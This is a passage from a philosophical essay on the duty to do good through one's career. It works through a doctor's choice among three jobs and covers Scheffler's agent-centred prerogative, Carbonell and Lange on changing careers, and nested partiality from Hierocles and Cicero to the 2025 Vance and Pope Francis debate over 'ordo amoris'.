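The two versions of the fair-share view could also have different implications for the doctor with three offers. For Cholbi, a job only has to do enough good, and the clinic job probably does, although someone with her opportunities may owe more than most. Murphy limits how much a person must sacrifice, and expects them to do as much good as they can within that limit. The doctor would therefore have to go abroad if her share of the sacrifice were 15 units or more, but could stay at home if it were less.

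### Kant's latitude

Kant also defended a limited duty to help, but he didn't base it on fair shares. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a man whose life is going well and who decides neither to harm nor to help others. Kant argues that the man cannot consistently will that everyone live this way, because he will sometimes need help himself.

*The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) describes beneficence as a wide, or imperfect, duty. Everyone must make other people's happiness one of their own ends, but they have some freedom to choose whom to help, how and how much. Kant says that people should give up some of their own welfare for others, but that no rule can fix how much, because this depends on what each person truly needs. He also lets people decide which of their talents to develop, in light of the kind of life they want to lead. A Kantian can therefore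 criticise someone for never helping anyone, without claiming that they must choose one particular career.

The latitude may be narrower than it sounds. Kant says that a wide duty permits one duty to limit another, for example love of one's neighbours in general by love of one's parents, but doesn't permit exceptions to the policy of helping. On a strict reading, the doctor could turn down the programme abroad to care for her father, but not because she wanted a quieter life. On a more lenient reading, someone who sincerely cares about others' happiness may, for reasons of their own, pass up some chances to promote it.

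Neither reading limits how much less good the chosen job may do. If the doctor may do 30 units of good at home instead of 120 abroad, it isn't clear why she couldn't still stay home if the programme abroad would do 12,000. A Kantian could say that anyone unmoved by a gap that large doesn't really have other people's happiness as an end, but this gives no way of telling how large a gap is too large.

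### How much less good is too much?

Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) suggests how to draw one. Scheffler keeps the impartial ranking of outcomes but gives each person a prerogative to count their own interests for more than other people's. He later stated the idea as a rule. A person may choose an option if, compared with each better alternative, it satisfies this condition:

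loss to others ≤ M × cost to oneself of the better alternative

M is the number by which people may multiply the weight of their own interests. If M were 1, nobody could count their own interests for more than anyone else's, and the rule would agree with utilitarianism. The higher M is, the more freedom people have to choose a career that does less good. Scheffler doesn't say what M should be.

| Option | Better alternative | Loss to others | Extra cost to the doctor of the better alternative | Lowest M at which the option passes |
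|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Health ministry | 33 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Clinic | Programme abroad | 90 | 15 | 6 |
| Health ministry | Programme abroad | 57 | 0 | None |

The clinic has to pass both comparisons, so the doctor may choose it only if M is at least 6 (90 divided by 15). If M is lower, she must go abroad.

The ministry post fails for any value of M. She would lose 15 units whether she took the post or went abroad, and the programme abroad would do 57 units more good. Since M multiplies the difference between her two losses, which is zero, raising it changes nothing.

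So if M is 6 or more, the doctor may go abroad or stay at the clinic, but she may not work at the ministry. This is strange, because the ministry post does more than twice as much good as the clinic post. The rule seems to imply that a friend who knew the doctor would never go abroad should steer her away from the ministry and towards the clinic.

Joe Horton describes this pattern in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A collapsing building is about to crush two children. A rescuer can save one or both, but will lose his arms if he saves either. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. But together these judgements suggest that someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither, which is very hard to believe. Dual-ranking theories, which score options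 separately for their moral value and their value to the agent, face the same problem.

Horton's solution makes the permission depend on what the person is willing to do. A rescuer can give the loss of his arms as his reason for saving neither child if he is unwilling to lose them for either. But if he is willing to lose them to save one child, he can't give that loss as his reason for leaving the other. Likewise, if the doctor were willing to give up 15 units to work at the ministry, she would have to go abroad instead. She could choose the clinic only if she were unwilling to make that sacrifice for either of the other jobs.

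The doctor's case is less clear-cut than the rescue. Saving both children includes saving the first one, so nobody loses. But if the doctor goes abroad instead of joining the ministry, her compatriots lose 60 units and her father loses 3. Comparing totals leaves out any special obligation she may have to them.

Scheffler's rule also leaves out her tie to her father. It counts his 10 units as a benefit to "others", with the same weight as 10 units for a stranger. She may stay at home only because she herself would lose 15 units by leaving. If she didn't mind leaving, the rule would require her to go, however much he needed her.

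### Does the rule permit too much?

Scheffler's rule weighs other people's losses by their size, regardless of whether the person causes them or only allows them. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Shelly Kagan objected that the rule would therefore permit people to harm others for their own ends. If a person may let a stranger die to avoid losing $10,000, the same weighting seems to permit killing a rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

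The doctor's figures lead to the same result. If M is 6, she may let strangers go without 90 units to spare herself a loss of 15. By the same calculation, she would be allowed to steal and sell the clinic's medicines, as long as she gained 15 units and her patients lost no more than 90.

Lowering M would rule out the theft, but it would also take away her permission to stay at home, because both depend on the same ratio. Kagan rejects such permissions altogether, so he doesn't think this is a reason to keep M high. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), he defends something close to the strict duty.

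In *Prerogatives Without Restrictions* (1992), Scheffler replied that the prerogative could be narrower, letting people give their own interests extra weight when deciding whether to prevent harm, but not when deciding whether to cause it. This is weaker than a full constraint, because it forbids causing harm only when the overall outcome would be worse.

This would forbid the doctor to steal the medicines but still let her work at the clinic. However, it depends on a moral difference between causing harm and allowing it, and Kagan doubts that anyone has justified that distinction. A deontologist who accepts a constraint against harm has a simpler answer, since the constraint forbids the theft whatever M is. Kagan's objection is therefore most serious for people who want permissions without constraints.

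### When the more useful career costs nothing

Scheffler's rule does not permit a person to do less good when doing more would require no sacrifice. Consistent with this, Bruno-Niño and Werner (2019) argue in *You Oughta Know* that people have a duty to put themselves in a position to do great good or prevent great harm, if they can do so permissibly and with little overall sacrifice. The duty is prima facie, so another duty can outweigh it.

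One of their cases is a foreseeable emergency. Jill learns one morning that Ben has swallowed a slow poison and will have a cardiac arrest that evening. She knows where he will have dinner, and she has been told not to contact anyone. She doesn't know how to do CPR but could learn from a website in a few hours. They think she ought to learn.

Bruno-Niño and Werner then extend the duty to longer commitments. In their example, Carrie would enjoy learning first aid as much as learning golf, and both would take the same time and effort. If she learned first aid, she could volunteer at a badly understaffed local clinic. They conclude that she should learn first aid. They apply the same reasoning to careers, arguing that a person should choose a career that helps others over one that doesn't if both would be equally good for that person, or if the helpful one involves a small sacrifice. The duty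 does not require the *most* helpful career, so the doctor could probably satisfy it at the ministry.

Pummer disagrees about careers that require no overall sacrifice. He imagines someone choosing between decades in medicine and decades in music. They would enjoy the work equally, but medicine pays much better, so it would be better for them overall. They would save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. Pummer calls this compensated altruism, because the person who helps others also benefits, and he thinks it is still permissible to choose music. He therefore rejects a principle from another of Horton's papers, that people ought to spare others significant harm whenever they can do so without a net sacrifice and without breaking a constraint.

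Scheffler's rule can't explain why a person may choose music, since medicine would leave them better off. Pummer suggests that people may choose between options that differ in their valuable features, such as creativity and wealth. This permission is stronger when the features differ more and when the person cares more about those of the less helpful option. A large difference can be enough even if the person favours those features only slightly. He thinks this supports Cholbi's claim that people needn't choose the career that does the most good.

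On Pummer's view, people must still help when the options barely differ. He imagines two careers that are identical except that one requires red-tinted glasses and the other green-tinted ones. If the career with green-tinted glasses would also save many lives, a person who doesn't mind which colour they wear must choose it. In an ordinary emergency, keeping mud off one's shoes is too small a benefit to justify letting someone die, however much one cares about it.

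Pummer also thinks people have more freedom to shape their own lives than to shape strangers' lives. Suppose you are driving to an interview that would start your career in music, which you mildly prefer to the medical career you would otherwise have. If you slow down, you will miss the interview but be able to save a life by donating a dollar. Pummer thinks you may keep driving. If you were a bus driver and the interview were a passenger's, he thinks you would have to slow down. He thinks you would also have to slow down if speeding to your own interview would release fumes that later killed someone. This last verdict avoids Kagan's objection, but only because Pummer holds that other people's rights limit the freedom to choose.

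Pummer's disagreement with Bruno-Niño and Werner is over whether a difference between two lives matters when the person would be equally content with either. Golf and first aid are different enough that Pummer might let Carrie choose golf, though that choice affects much less of her life than a choice of career would. His case for music relies heavily on intuition, and a sceptic may suspect that people who share the intuition are still picturing a musician who gives up something she loves. He offers no way to measure how different two careers are, and accepts that the permission to choose music could disappear if helping made the person much better off. So we can't tell from his view how many lives a person may leave unsaved to play music.

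However, it might allow the doctor to take the ministry post. Making health policy at home and treating patients abroad are very different kinds of work, and she might value influence over her own country's hospitals. If so, she could choose the ministry even though she would do 57 units more good in the programme without sacrificing anything more. That would avoid the strange result that she would be permitted to do 30 units of good or 120, but not 63.

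### Changing careers

Many people who wonder whether they should do more good already have a career. In *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, Lange asks whether an aspiring philosopher may take a postdoctoral post instead of a job helping people who are very badly off. He accepts Sarah Buss's argument that all existing defences of such a choice fail, and offers a new defence, which he calls Career Conservatism.

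Lange draws on G. A. Cohen's argument for valuing things that already exist. Someone who has used the same fountain pen for 15 years may reasonably refuse to swap it for a better one, because they have a history with this pen. Lange argues that a career can have this kind of personal value too. A person who has spent years becoming a philosopher would lose something by switching, even to a career that is more valuable overall, which gives them a reason to stay.

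Lange admits the argument is limited. It gives little support to a student who has barely started, and at most it supports changing slowly. He doesn't say how much personal value a career has, only that it isn't trivial, so it is hard to know how many people's urgent needs it could outweigh. A commenter on the essay adds that becoming a better moral agent may also be a long-standing project, in which case the argument applies to both options. For the doctor, Career Conservatism gives no reason to prefer the clinic to the programme, since she would treat patients in either job. It might count against the ministry, if the post would take her away from patients altogether.

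While Lange defends staying in a less helpful career, Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, argues that people sometimes have a duty to stay in a more helpful one. Her main example is Roz, a 39-year-old surgeon who repairs a rare heart defect in children. Without Roz, some of the children might die on the way to distant hospitals. She likes her work and isn't burnt out, but she is considering leaving for several years to do a doctorate in French literature. Carbonell thinks Roz must stay because of her expertise, even though she had no duty to become a surgeon.

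Carbonell argues that knowledge can be the last thing needed to create a duty. If a man collapses on a train platform and nobody there knows CPR, nobody has a duty to perform it. But once one of the commuters has taken a course, that commuter must help if another man collapses. Becoming a surgeon takes much longer, but Carbonell thinks it creates duties in the same way. She also thinks that Roz's duty is no weaker if other surgeons could do the work but are shirking, which is another problem for the fair-share view.

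Carbonell proposes that a person with duties of this kind may quit once they have met their immediate obligations, provided they either move to work that does roughly as much good or find a comparable replacement. Roz would first have to operate on the children already on her list. She could leave the day after the last operation if another surgeon took over. Her book on French literature would probably not count as work that does as much good.

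Roz therefore has less freedom than someone who studied French literature from the beginning and never saved anyone. A student who foresaw this might avoid medical school. Carbonell protects people who are still training, so a medical student needn't drop out to work in a rural area that needs her, but people who have qualified do bear the burden. Bruno-Niño and Werner's duty to learn would reduce the difference, since it also applies to people who haven't yet chosen a career. Some difference would remain, because that duty lapses when it requires more than a small sacrifice.

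Carbonell's and Lange's arguments both give people reasons to stay in their current careers. The philosopher has a reason to remain a philosopher, and the surgeon has a duty to remain a surgeon. If both arguments are right, how much good a person must do in mid-career depends heavily on the career they chose at 18 or 20, yet neither Carbonell nor Lange thinks morality required that person to choose the most useful one.

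Suppose the doctor had gone abroad years ago and become the only surgeon in the region. By Carbonell's rule, she couldn't leave simply because she missed home. She would have to find a replacement or other work that did about as much good. But Carbonell allows stronger duties to override the duty to stay. Her example is Eve, an astronaut specially trained to repair the space station. Eve may not abandon a planned mission because she would rather be an ice skater, but she may if her only child falls gravely ill. If a father's illness can matter in the same way, the doctor's duty to her father would justify going home without waiting for a replacement.

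## What does it mean to say that closer people come first?

If a child's illness can justify abandoning a space mission, as Carbonell thinks, then some people's needs have a special claim on a person's work. Partiality means giving more weight to some people's interests because of their relation to oneself. Many people extend it well beyond their families. They hold a view called nested partiality, that a person owes most to family, less to the community, less again to the nation and least to the rest of humanity. Philosophers and theologians have held versions of it for more than two thousand years, but they have rarely said exactly how much priority closer people should have.

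### Circles in Greek and Roman ethics

The second-century Stoic Hierocles gave the view its best-known image. In an extract that Ramelli and Konstan translate in *Hierocles the Stoic*, he pictures each person's mind as the centre of ten circles. The smallest contains the body and whatever serves it. The second contains parents, siblings, wife and children, the third contains grandparents, uncles, aunts, cousins, nieces and nephews, and the fourth contains all other relatives. The other six add, in order, the people of one's district, tribe, city, neighbouring cities and ethnicity, and finally the whole human race.

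Hierocles wanted people to draw these circles inward, so that they would try to treat cousins more like siblings and distant relatives more like cousins. He accepted that distance in blood "will subtract something of goodwill", but thought effort could make up for part of the loss. He suggested calling cousins "brothers" and aunts "mothers", because the names would encourage affection.

Drawing the circles inward brings them closer together without changing their order. Hierocles also thought it utter madness to court strangers while neglecting one's own brothers. But he was objecting there to neglect, and he didn't say that a brother's every wish comes before a stranger's urgent need.

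The Roman statesman Cicero had already tried to rank these duties in *On Duties* (44 BC). He thought society holds together best when people show kindness to others in proportion to how close they are. They should give strangers whatever they can give without loss, such as running water, a light from the fire or honest advice. But one person's means are limited and there are always more people in need, so anyone who gave freely to everyone would have nothing left for friends.

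Cicero's ranking seems to depend more on gratitude and dependence than on closeness. Country and parents come first because they have done the most for us. Children and the rest of the household come next because they have nobody else to rely on, and other relatives come after them. Closeness alone wouldn't put country first, since fellow citizens are in the seventh of Hierocles' circles.

For Cicero, the order also depends on the kind of help. A person should help a neighbour with the harvest before a brother or a friend, but should defend a relative or a friend in court before a neighbour. He adds that we should consider what each person can or can't get without us, which is close to the modern idea of replaceability. On this view, the doctor should ask who else could look after her father. Cicero wanted people to become "good calculators of duty", adding and subtracting to work out what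 they owe each person, but he didn't give the duties numerical weights.

Later in the same book he discusses how to choose a way of life, and doesn't apply his ranking. He calls the choice "the most difficult problem in the world", because people have to make it when they are young and their judgement is weakest. He tells them to follow their own nature, even if another career would be nobler, just as actors choose the parts that suit them and not the best plays. He says anyone who finds they have chosen wrongly should change, gradually if necessary.

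Cicero is stricter about public service. He thinks people with a talent for government should stand for office, and he excuses only those with poor health, a genius for learning or some equally good reason. If the doctor were a gifted administrator, Cicero would probably favour the ministry. But he ranks parents and country together at the top, so her father's illness might be a good enough excuse.

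### Graded and equal care in China

Chinese philosophers had been arguing about the same question for centuries. Mozi taught *jian ai*, usually translated as "impartial care" or "inclusive care". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* dates him to the late fifth and early fourth centuries BC. The later Confucian philosopher Mencius replied that caring for everyone is "tantamount to turning one's back on one's father", as translated in Lee (2023), *Interstate Relational Ethics*. Mencius is usually read as defending graded love, which is strongest towards one's own parents, against a demand to care for everyone equally.

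That reading may exaggerate the difference. Mozi's followers, the Mohists, valued devotion to parents and used it to argue for impartial care. They reasoned that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, so he should begin by treating other people's parents well. Some scholars think Mencius misunderstood or misrepresented them. Lee suggests that the quarrel was mainly about states, since the Mohists opposed wars of aggression while Mencius thought a benevolent ruler might have to conquer the other states to bring peace.

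Mencius also argued with a Mohist called Yi Zhi about funerals, and objected that the Mohists had "two roots". Many readers take him to mean that natural love for parents rules out inclusive care. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* instead interprets the phrase as a complaint that the Mohists held both particular and universal attitudes. If so, the Mohists were trying to combine family ties with care for everyone, and Mencius was criticising the combination.

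Confucians, too, thought concern should extend beyond the family. Axtell's *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology* discusses the modern Confucian scholar Tu Weiming, who describes moral growth as an expansion through a series of circles. For Tu, someone who cares only about their parents has escaped egoism but is still confined to nepotism, and someone whose concern stops at the national border is confined to chauvinism.

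Tu's claim is about how people learn to care for others. It doesn't imply that a family's interests must always outweigh those of strangers. The doctor may have learned compassion by looking after her father, and that compassion might now lead her to take the job abroad.

### The Christian order of love

Christian writers discuss these priorities under the name *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love". In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, the theologian Stephen Pope (2026) traces the idea to Augustine, who wrote around AD 400. Augustine thought Christians should love everyone equally, in the sense of wanting what is good for them. But since nobody can help everyone, he thought people should take special care of those whom time, place or opportunity has brought close to them, "as if by chance".

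Augustine imagines that you have something to give away and meet two people who are equally needy and equally close to you. The fairest solution is to draw lots. He suggests treating closeness as a kind of lot that has already been drawn. On this account, a father doesn't matter more than a stranger, but his closeness is a fair way to decide who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. However, because Augustine's two people are equally needy, the comparison gives much less support to helping a father who needs help less than the stranger does.

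In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas kept Augustine's two criteria of need and connection. He compared love to a furnace, which shows its strength by warming distant objects but gives the most heat to whatever is near. He also held that different people come first in different parts of life, with relatives first in matters of nature, fellow citizens in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield. On giving to the poor, he said people should first provide for themselves and those in their charge, then use what remains to help others in need.

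Aquinas allows exceptions. He says a person should sometimes help someone who is much holier, in greater want and more useful to the common good before someone closer to them, especially when the latter is not very close, has no special claim at that moment and is not in urgent need. The doctor's father is a close relative and ailing, so this passage alone would probably not lead her to go abroad.

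Catholic moral handbooks later turned the order of love into longer lists. Stephen Pope's example is a mid-twentieth-century manual by John McHugh and Charles Callan, which ranks people in this order: wife, children, parents, siblings, other relatives, friends, servants, people of the same town, state and country, and everyone else. It places children above parents, while Cicero had placed parents above children. But McHugh and Callan say that a parent has a stronger claim than a stranger only when the two are in equal need. If only the stranger is in need, the stranger should get more help.

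### Sidgwick's list

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick set out what he took to be the common-sense view. On this view, people owe kindness to their parents, spouse and children, to other relatives to a lesser degree, and to friends and anyone who has done them a service. They owe more to neighbours and compatriots than to others and, Sidgwick added, "perhaps" more to members of their own race. They owe their country the greatest sacrifices when it needs them. They owe everyone else only small favours, although people in distress or urgent need have a claim to special kindness.

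Sidgwick asked whether these duties were precise enough to count as self-evident principles, and concluded that they were not. He describes one parent who gives up important work, which perhaps nobody else will do, to leave his children slightly richer, and another who brings his children close to starvation while he perfects an invention. Sidgwick thinks common sense condemns both, but he can't find a clear principle for drawing the line between them. He also finds no agreement on whether grown children must respect their parents' wishes when choosing a profession, or on whether people who emigrate still have duties to the community they were born in.

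Sidgwick doubted that even parents' duties to their own children were self-evident. He imagined being stranded on a desert island with his family and finding an abandoned orphan there. If the orphan depended on him as much as his own children did, it was not obvious to him that he owed the orphan less.

The list has also changed since Sidgwick's time. In *Outsiders*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer compares Sidgwick's list with a similar one by the contemporary philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, which includes family, city, clan, tribe and nation but not race. Few moral philosophers would now defend Sidgwick's racial clause, though he thought his readers might accept it. A ranking is therefore not justified just because it seems obvious at a particular time and place.

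### Vance, Francis and the Good Samaritan

The order of love became a political issue in late January 2025, when US Vice President J. D. Vance used it on Fox News to defend the Trump administration's immigration policy. Vance, a Catholic convert, said that compassion belongs first to one's fellow citizens, but that this does not mean hating foreigners. He called it a very Christian idea to love your family, then your neighbour, then your community, then your fellow citizens, and only "after that" to prioritise the rest of the world. He accused the far left of reversing this order.

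When the former British politician Rory Stewart criticised these remarks, Vance told readers on X to "just google 'ordo amoris'". He asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to his own children as to a stranger thousands of miles away. According to Stephen Pope, the exchange had more than 21 million views within a week.

Pope Francis appeared to respond in a letter to the US bishops on 10 February, which also condemned the administration's mass deportations. *On Political Boundaries and Christian Love*, an essay by the theologian MT Dávila in Contending Modernities, quotes his statement that Christian love is "not a concentric expansion of interests". Francis wrote that people discover the true order of love by reflecting on the parable of the Good Samaritan and a love "open to all, without exception". In the parable, robbers injure a traveller badly and leave him by the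 road. A priest and a Levite, who belong to his own people, pass him by, but a Samaritan stops, treats his wounds and pays for his care at an inn.

Religion News Service asked a White House official for comment for its article *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025), and the official pointed to an interview with Tom Homan, who was in charge of border policy. Homan, also a Catholic, had said the pope should concentrate on the Church and leave the border to the government.

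Theologians and religious commentators have taken both sides. Vance's defenders include R. R. Reno, who edits the religious magazine *First Things* and argued that nobody can love every neighbour in the same way and to the same degree. Eric Sammons, who edits the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, read the parable as a lesson in helping outsiders when the opportunity arises, without neglecting one's primary duties. James Orr read it as a call to care for anyone who comes within one's "practical concern", whatever their differences, but not to help all victims everywhere.

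Among the critics, Terence Sweeney argues that Augustine wanted to broaden people's love, and that Vance used the idea to narrow it. Frederick Bauerschmidt, a scholar of Aquinas, and the lawyer Maureen Sweeney write that for Aquinas closeness does not always outweigh urgent need, and that prudent people must judge complex cases for themselves. Stephen Pope accepts Reno's point that people can't love everyone equally, but denies that this permits them to ignore the rest of humanity. He argues that Vance's single set of circles would put a relative's minor needs ahead of a destitute stranger's extreme ones, which the Catholic tradition rejects.

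Vance ranked the groups without saying how much a person must do for one before moving on to the next. Stephen Pope is right that this omission matters. People could always do more for their families and fellow citizens, so if they had to do everything possible for them first, they might never help anyone else.

The two sides disagree less about families than the public argument suggested. In *'Ordo Amoris' according to JD Vance and Pope Francis*, the Catholic writer Anthony McCarthy imagines the Samaritan's own son lying beside the stranger with equally serious injuries. He thinks any father should help his son first, but that a son's minor ailment should not come before a stranger's life. Reno and Stephen Pope could probably accept both judgements.

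They would find it harder to agree about people far away. McCarthy quotes the philosopher David Oderberg, who points out that the Samaritan became responsible for the traveller by coming near him and being able to help. Timothy O'Malley, a critic of Vance, also told Religion News Service that our neighbours are the people who come to us face to face. But Francis and Stephen Pope extend the parable to suffering people we will never meet. La Civiltà Cattolica's *Vatican newspaper joins discussion of ordo amoris* records that the argument continued nearly a year later, when the Vatican newspaper published an article by the Jesuit Jean-Pierre Sonnet on becoming "actively close" to others.

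Choosing a career complicates the idea that people are responsible for whoever comes near them, because a career helps to determine who that will be. The strangers abroad are distant from the doctor now, but she will see them every day if she takes the job, and the townspeople if she stays at the clinic. She can follow Oderberg's principle in either place by helping the patients in front of her, so she can't use it to decide where to work.

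The immigration dispute was also about what governments should do. Vance was talking partly about his responsibilities as an American leader, and a government may owe its own citizens things that a private person doesn't owe them. But Stephen Pope argues that wealthy states can't excuse themselves by pointing to how little one individual can do. That excuse is more plausible for the doctor, who has only one working life.

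### Four versions of the view

"Closer people come first" can mean at least four things, and they don't all recommend the same job to the doctor.

The most demanding interpretation is strict priority, under which the closer person's interests always take precedence. The doctor must compare the jobs by what they do for her father, and consider the townspeople only if two jobs are equally good for him. Her compatriots matter only if there is still a tie, and strangers come last. The clinic gives her father 10 units, the ministry 3 and the programme abroad nothing, so she must choose the clinic. She would have to choose it even if the programme did a million units of good, and even if the ministry gave her father 9.9 units.

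Few of the writers above would accept strict priority for closer people. McHugh and Callan rank people in a long list but let a stranger's need override the ranking. Cicero weighs several considerations against one another, and Aquinas allows urgent need to change the order. Stephen Pope's objection to Vance is also to strict priority.

At the other extreme, closeness might only break ties. Sidgwick reports that many people hold this view about cousins. They think we should help a cousin before a stranger if other things are equal, but should not prefer an unpromising cousin to a promising stranger. On this view, the doctor would have to go abroad, where she would do the most good. Her father would affect her choice only if two jobs did equal good.

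A utilitarian could accept almost all of this, since the tie-breaker only chooses between outcomes that are equally good by utilitarian standards. The tie-breaker might matter more in practice than in the example. Estimates of a career's impact are so rough that a person often can't tell which of two jobs does more good, and could reasonably treat them as tied.

A third possibility is a floor, meaning that people must fulfil certain basic duties to those close to them and may then choose freely. Aquinas's rule about giving to the poor is similar in that dependants come first, but he thinks people have a duty to use what remains for those in need. Vance's phrase "after that" could also describe a floor, if he meant that people can turn to the rest of the world once their families and fellow citizens have enough.

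The doctor's options depend on how much her father needs from her. If he needs 3 units or less, she may choose the clinic or the ministry. If he needs more than 3 but no more than 10, she may choose only the clinic. These figures measure what he gains from her choice, not how well off he already is. If her sister or a paid carer already meets his basic needs, the floor is met whatever she chooses, and she may take any of the three jobs.

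Unlike strict priority, a floor lets the doctor stop putting her father's interests first once he has enough. But if he were even slightly below that level, she would still have to stay at home, whatever happened to the strangers.

The remaining version is weighting, which multiplies the benefits to each group by a factor that is larger for closer people:

weighted value = (father's weight × his benefit) + (town's weight × its benefit) + (nation's weight × its benefit) + (strangers' weight × their benefit)

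Suppose the weights for father, town, nation and strangers are 5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The clinic scores 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90, the ministry scores 5 × 3 + 1.5 × 60 = 105, and the programme scores 120. The table compares this with two other sets of weights.

| Weights for father, town, nation and strangers | Clinic | Ministry | Programme abroad | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 90 | 105 | 120 | Programme abroad |
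| 8, 2, 2, 1 | 120 | 144 | 120 | Ministry |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 160 | 150 | 120 | Clinic |

In every row, the doctor's father gets the most weight and strangers the least, but each row leads to a different job. So if someone tells her only that closer people come first, she still doesn't know which offer to accept. She also needs to know which version they mean and, if it is weighting, how large the weights are.

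Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. With weights of 8, 2, 1.5 and 1, the clinic and the programme tie at 120 and the ministry comes last with 114. Raising the nation's weight from 1.5 to 2 adds 30 points to the ministry's score and moves it from last to first. Because the ministry would help her compatriots so much, the doctor's decision can depend more on the weight she gives them than on how much she favours her father.

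Following Hierocles' advice to draw the circles inward could also change the result. If the doctor's weights went from 10, 3, 2 and 1 to 5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the order would stay the same, with her father first, but she would now have to go abroad instead of staying at the clinic.

Weighting allows a large enough benefit to strangers to outweigh any benefit to a parent. With the weights in the last row, the doctor would have to go abroad if the programme did more than 160 units of good. Weighting therefore fits the common judgement that a stranger's life matters more than a son's minor ailment. The weights apply only to her, so they don't imply that her father's well-being is worth more in itself. A doctor whose own father lived near the programme would give the same people different weights.

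A single set of weights may still be too simple for Aquinas or Cicero, who thought that priorities vary with the kind of help. Aquinas might put the doctor's father first when he is ill and needs care, and her fellow citizens first when she is deciding how to serve the public. This works well when she can do each at a different time, but it is less useful for choosing a job, because she can accept only one of the three offers and has to compare her father's care with the nation's health.

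## Can duties to family and friends be derived from the general good?

One way to justify the doctor's multiplying the benefits to her father by 5 or 10 is to appeal to the general good. The world goes better when people look after their own families and friends, so even a utilitarian should want them to do it. Her duty to her father would then rest on the same principle as her reason to help strangers.

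### Godwin's fire

In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagined that you can rescue only one person from a fire, either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid who is your mother. Fénelon is about to write *Télémaque*, a book that will benefit thousands of readers. Godwin concluded that you must save Fénelon, and asked what "magic" there was in the word "my" that could "overturn the decisions of everlasting truth". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) adds that he wasn't a typical utilitarian, because he tied the good so closely to truth and wisdom.

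The clergyman Samuel Parr preached a sermon against this "universal philanthropy". According to Singer, Parr argued that our strongest and most lasting passions are for the people close to us, and that morality should not demand what human beings cannot give.

Godwin later moderated his position. In 1797 he married the writer Mary Wollstonecraft, who died that September after giving birth and left him to bring up two small girls. He revised the *Enquiry* twice, and in an 1801 reply to Parr he admitted errors. He kept his impartial standard but now allowed for the love of parents and children within it. Most utilitarians have since taken a similar position.

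Parr's objection applies better to rescuing someone from a fire than to choosing a career. Few people could leave their mother to burn, whatever theory they held. But many doctors do take jobs far from ailing parents, so the doctor can't justify staying by saying that going abroad is more than human nature allows, and she needs an argument that staying would be better.

### Affection and expectation

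John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick both argued that duties to family and friends can be derived from the general good. Mill wrote that few hurts are greater than being let down in an hour of need by someone on whom we "habitually and with full assurance relied". Sidgwick thought that natural affection leads people to do good to a few others, and that stifling it would leave only "a very feeble counterpoise to self-love". Someone who learned not to love anyone in particular would probably become selfish rather than equally devoted to everybody. Sidgwick added that people expect their relatives to act on affection and suffer when they don't.

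These are good reasons for the doctor to take her father's feelings seriously, but she mustn't count them twice. The 10 units he would gain from the clinic already include his relief at not being abandoned. Net of her own loss, the programme abroad does 105 units of good and the clinic 30. Staying would be better only if it had further effects worth more than 75 units, such as keeping up other parents' trust in their children. One doctor's choice is unlikely to matter that much to people outside her family.

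Expectation is also a fragile basis for a duty. Suppose the doctor's father had dementia and no longer knew who was sitting with him. He would expect nothing from her and feel no disappointment if she left, yet many people would think she owed him just as much as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the friend and the stranger has the same weakness, since the derived duty has no weight there because neglecting it does more good. A genuine special duty still has some weight when a stronger consideration overrides it, so the person who neglects it has reason for regret and perhaps owes an apology.

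One repair, which the encyclopedia credits to Barry Maguire (2017), is to treat people's care for their own families as valuable in itself, in addition to the happiness it produces. The doctor's staying at home would then have a value that no replacement at the clinic could supply. But a consequentialist who values such care must want as much of it as possible. If the programme abroad would cure twenty people who could then go home and nurse their own parents, on this view the doctor should leave her father and go.

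A utilitarian can accept all this and deny that it is a problem. If the doctor does more good by going abroad, counting every effect on her father, the utilitarian sees no further duty to him that she would be neglecting. This reply is consistent, but a utilitarian who gives it must give up the claim that utilitarianism can capture what most people mean when they say that she owes her father something.

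### Two levels of moral thinking

The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare asked which habits of thought do the most good, rather than which individual acts do. He argued that people who tried to calculate the consequences of every decision would often get them wrong, because they would be hurried, under pressure and personally involved. In everyday life, he thought, they need simple principles they can follow without much reflection, such as keeping promises and looking after their children. In calmer moments, at what Hare called the critical level, they should ask whether those principles are the ones that do the most good, counting everyone's good equally.

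The best-known objection to justifying affection in this way is Williams's remark about "one thought too many". In his example, a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. She might reasonably hope that he would save her simply because she is his wife, without also thinking that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

Singer applies the objection to visiting a friend in hospital. We should go because he is our friend and is ill, not because we have worked out that visiting the sick is the most efficient use of an afternoon. Singer agrees, and says Hare's theory explains why, since it places the extra thought at the critical level rather than during the visit. He adds that a philosopher who never has this thought has "one thought too few", since racial loyalty once seemed as natural to many people as family loyalty does, and they could decide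 which of the two to keep only by reflecting.

The reply works well for the hospital visit. It may not fully answer Williams, who could object to the condition as well as to its timing. The friend might still feel less loved if he learned that the visitor's affection had passed a test, and that the visitor would have tried to weaken it if it had failed. However, most people accept some conditions of this kind, and few would want a friend to stay loyal after discovering that the loyalty was doing terrible harm.

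### Which ties pass Singer's test?

Singer turns Hare's critical level into a test, by which we should accept a special duty only if we can justify, from an impartial point of view, people believing that they have it. He applies the test to Sidgwick's list.

Parents' partiality towards their children is easy to justify by the general good. Suppressing it would take constant supervision and would probably fail. Singer cites the early Israeli kibbutzim, some of which raised all their children in a communal house and frowned on parents who showed particular love for their own. Mothers crept in at night to kiss and hold their sleeping children. Children also tend to do better with loving parents than with paid staff, however skilled.

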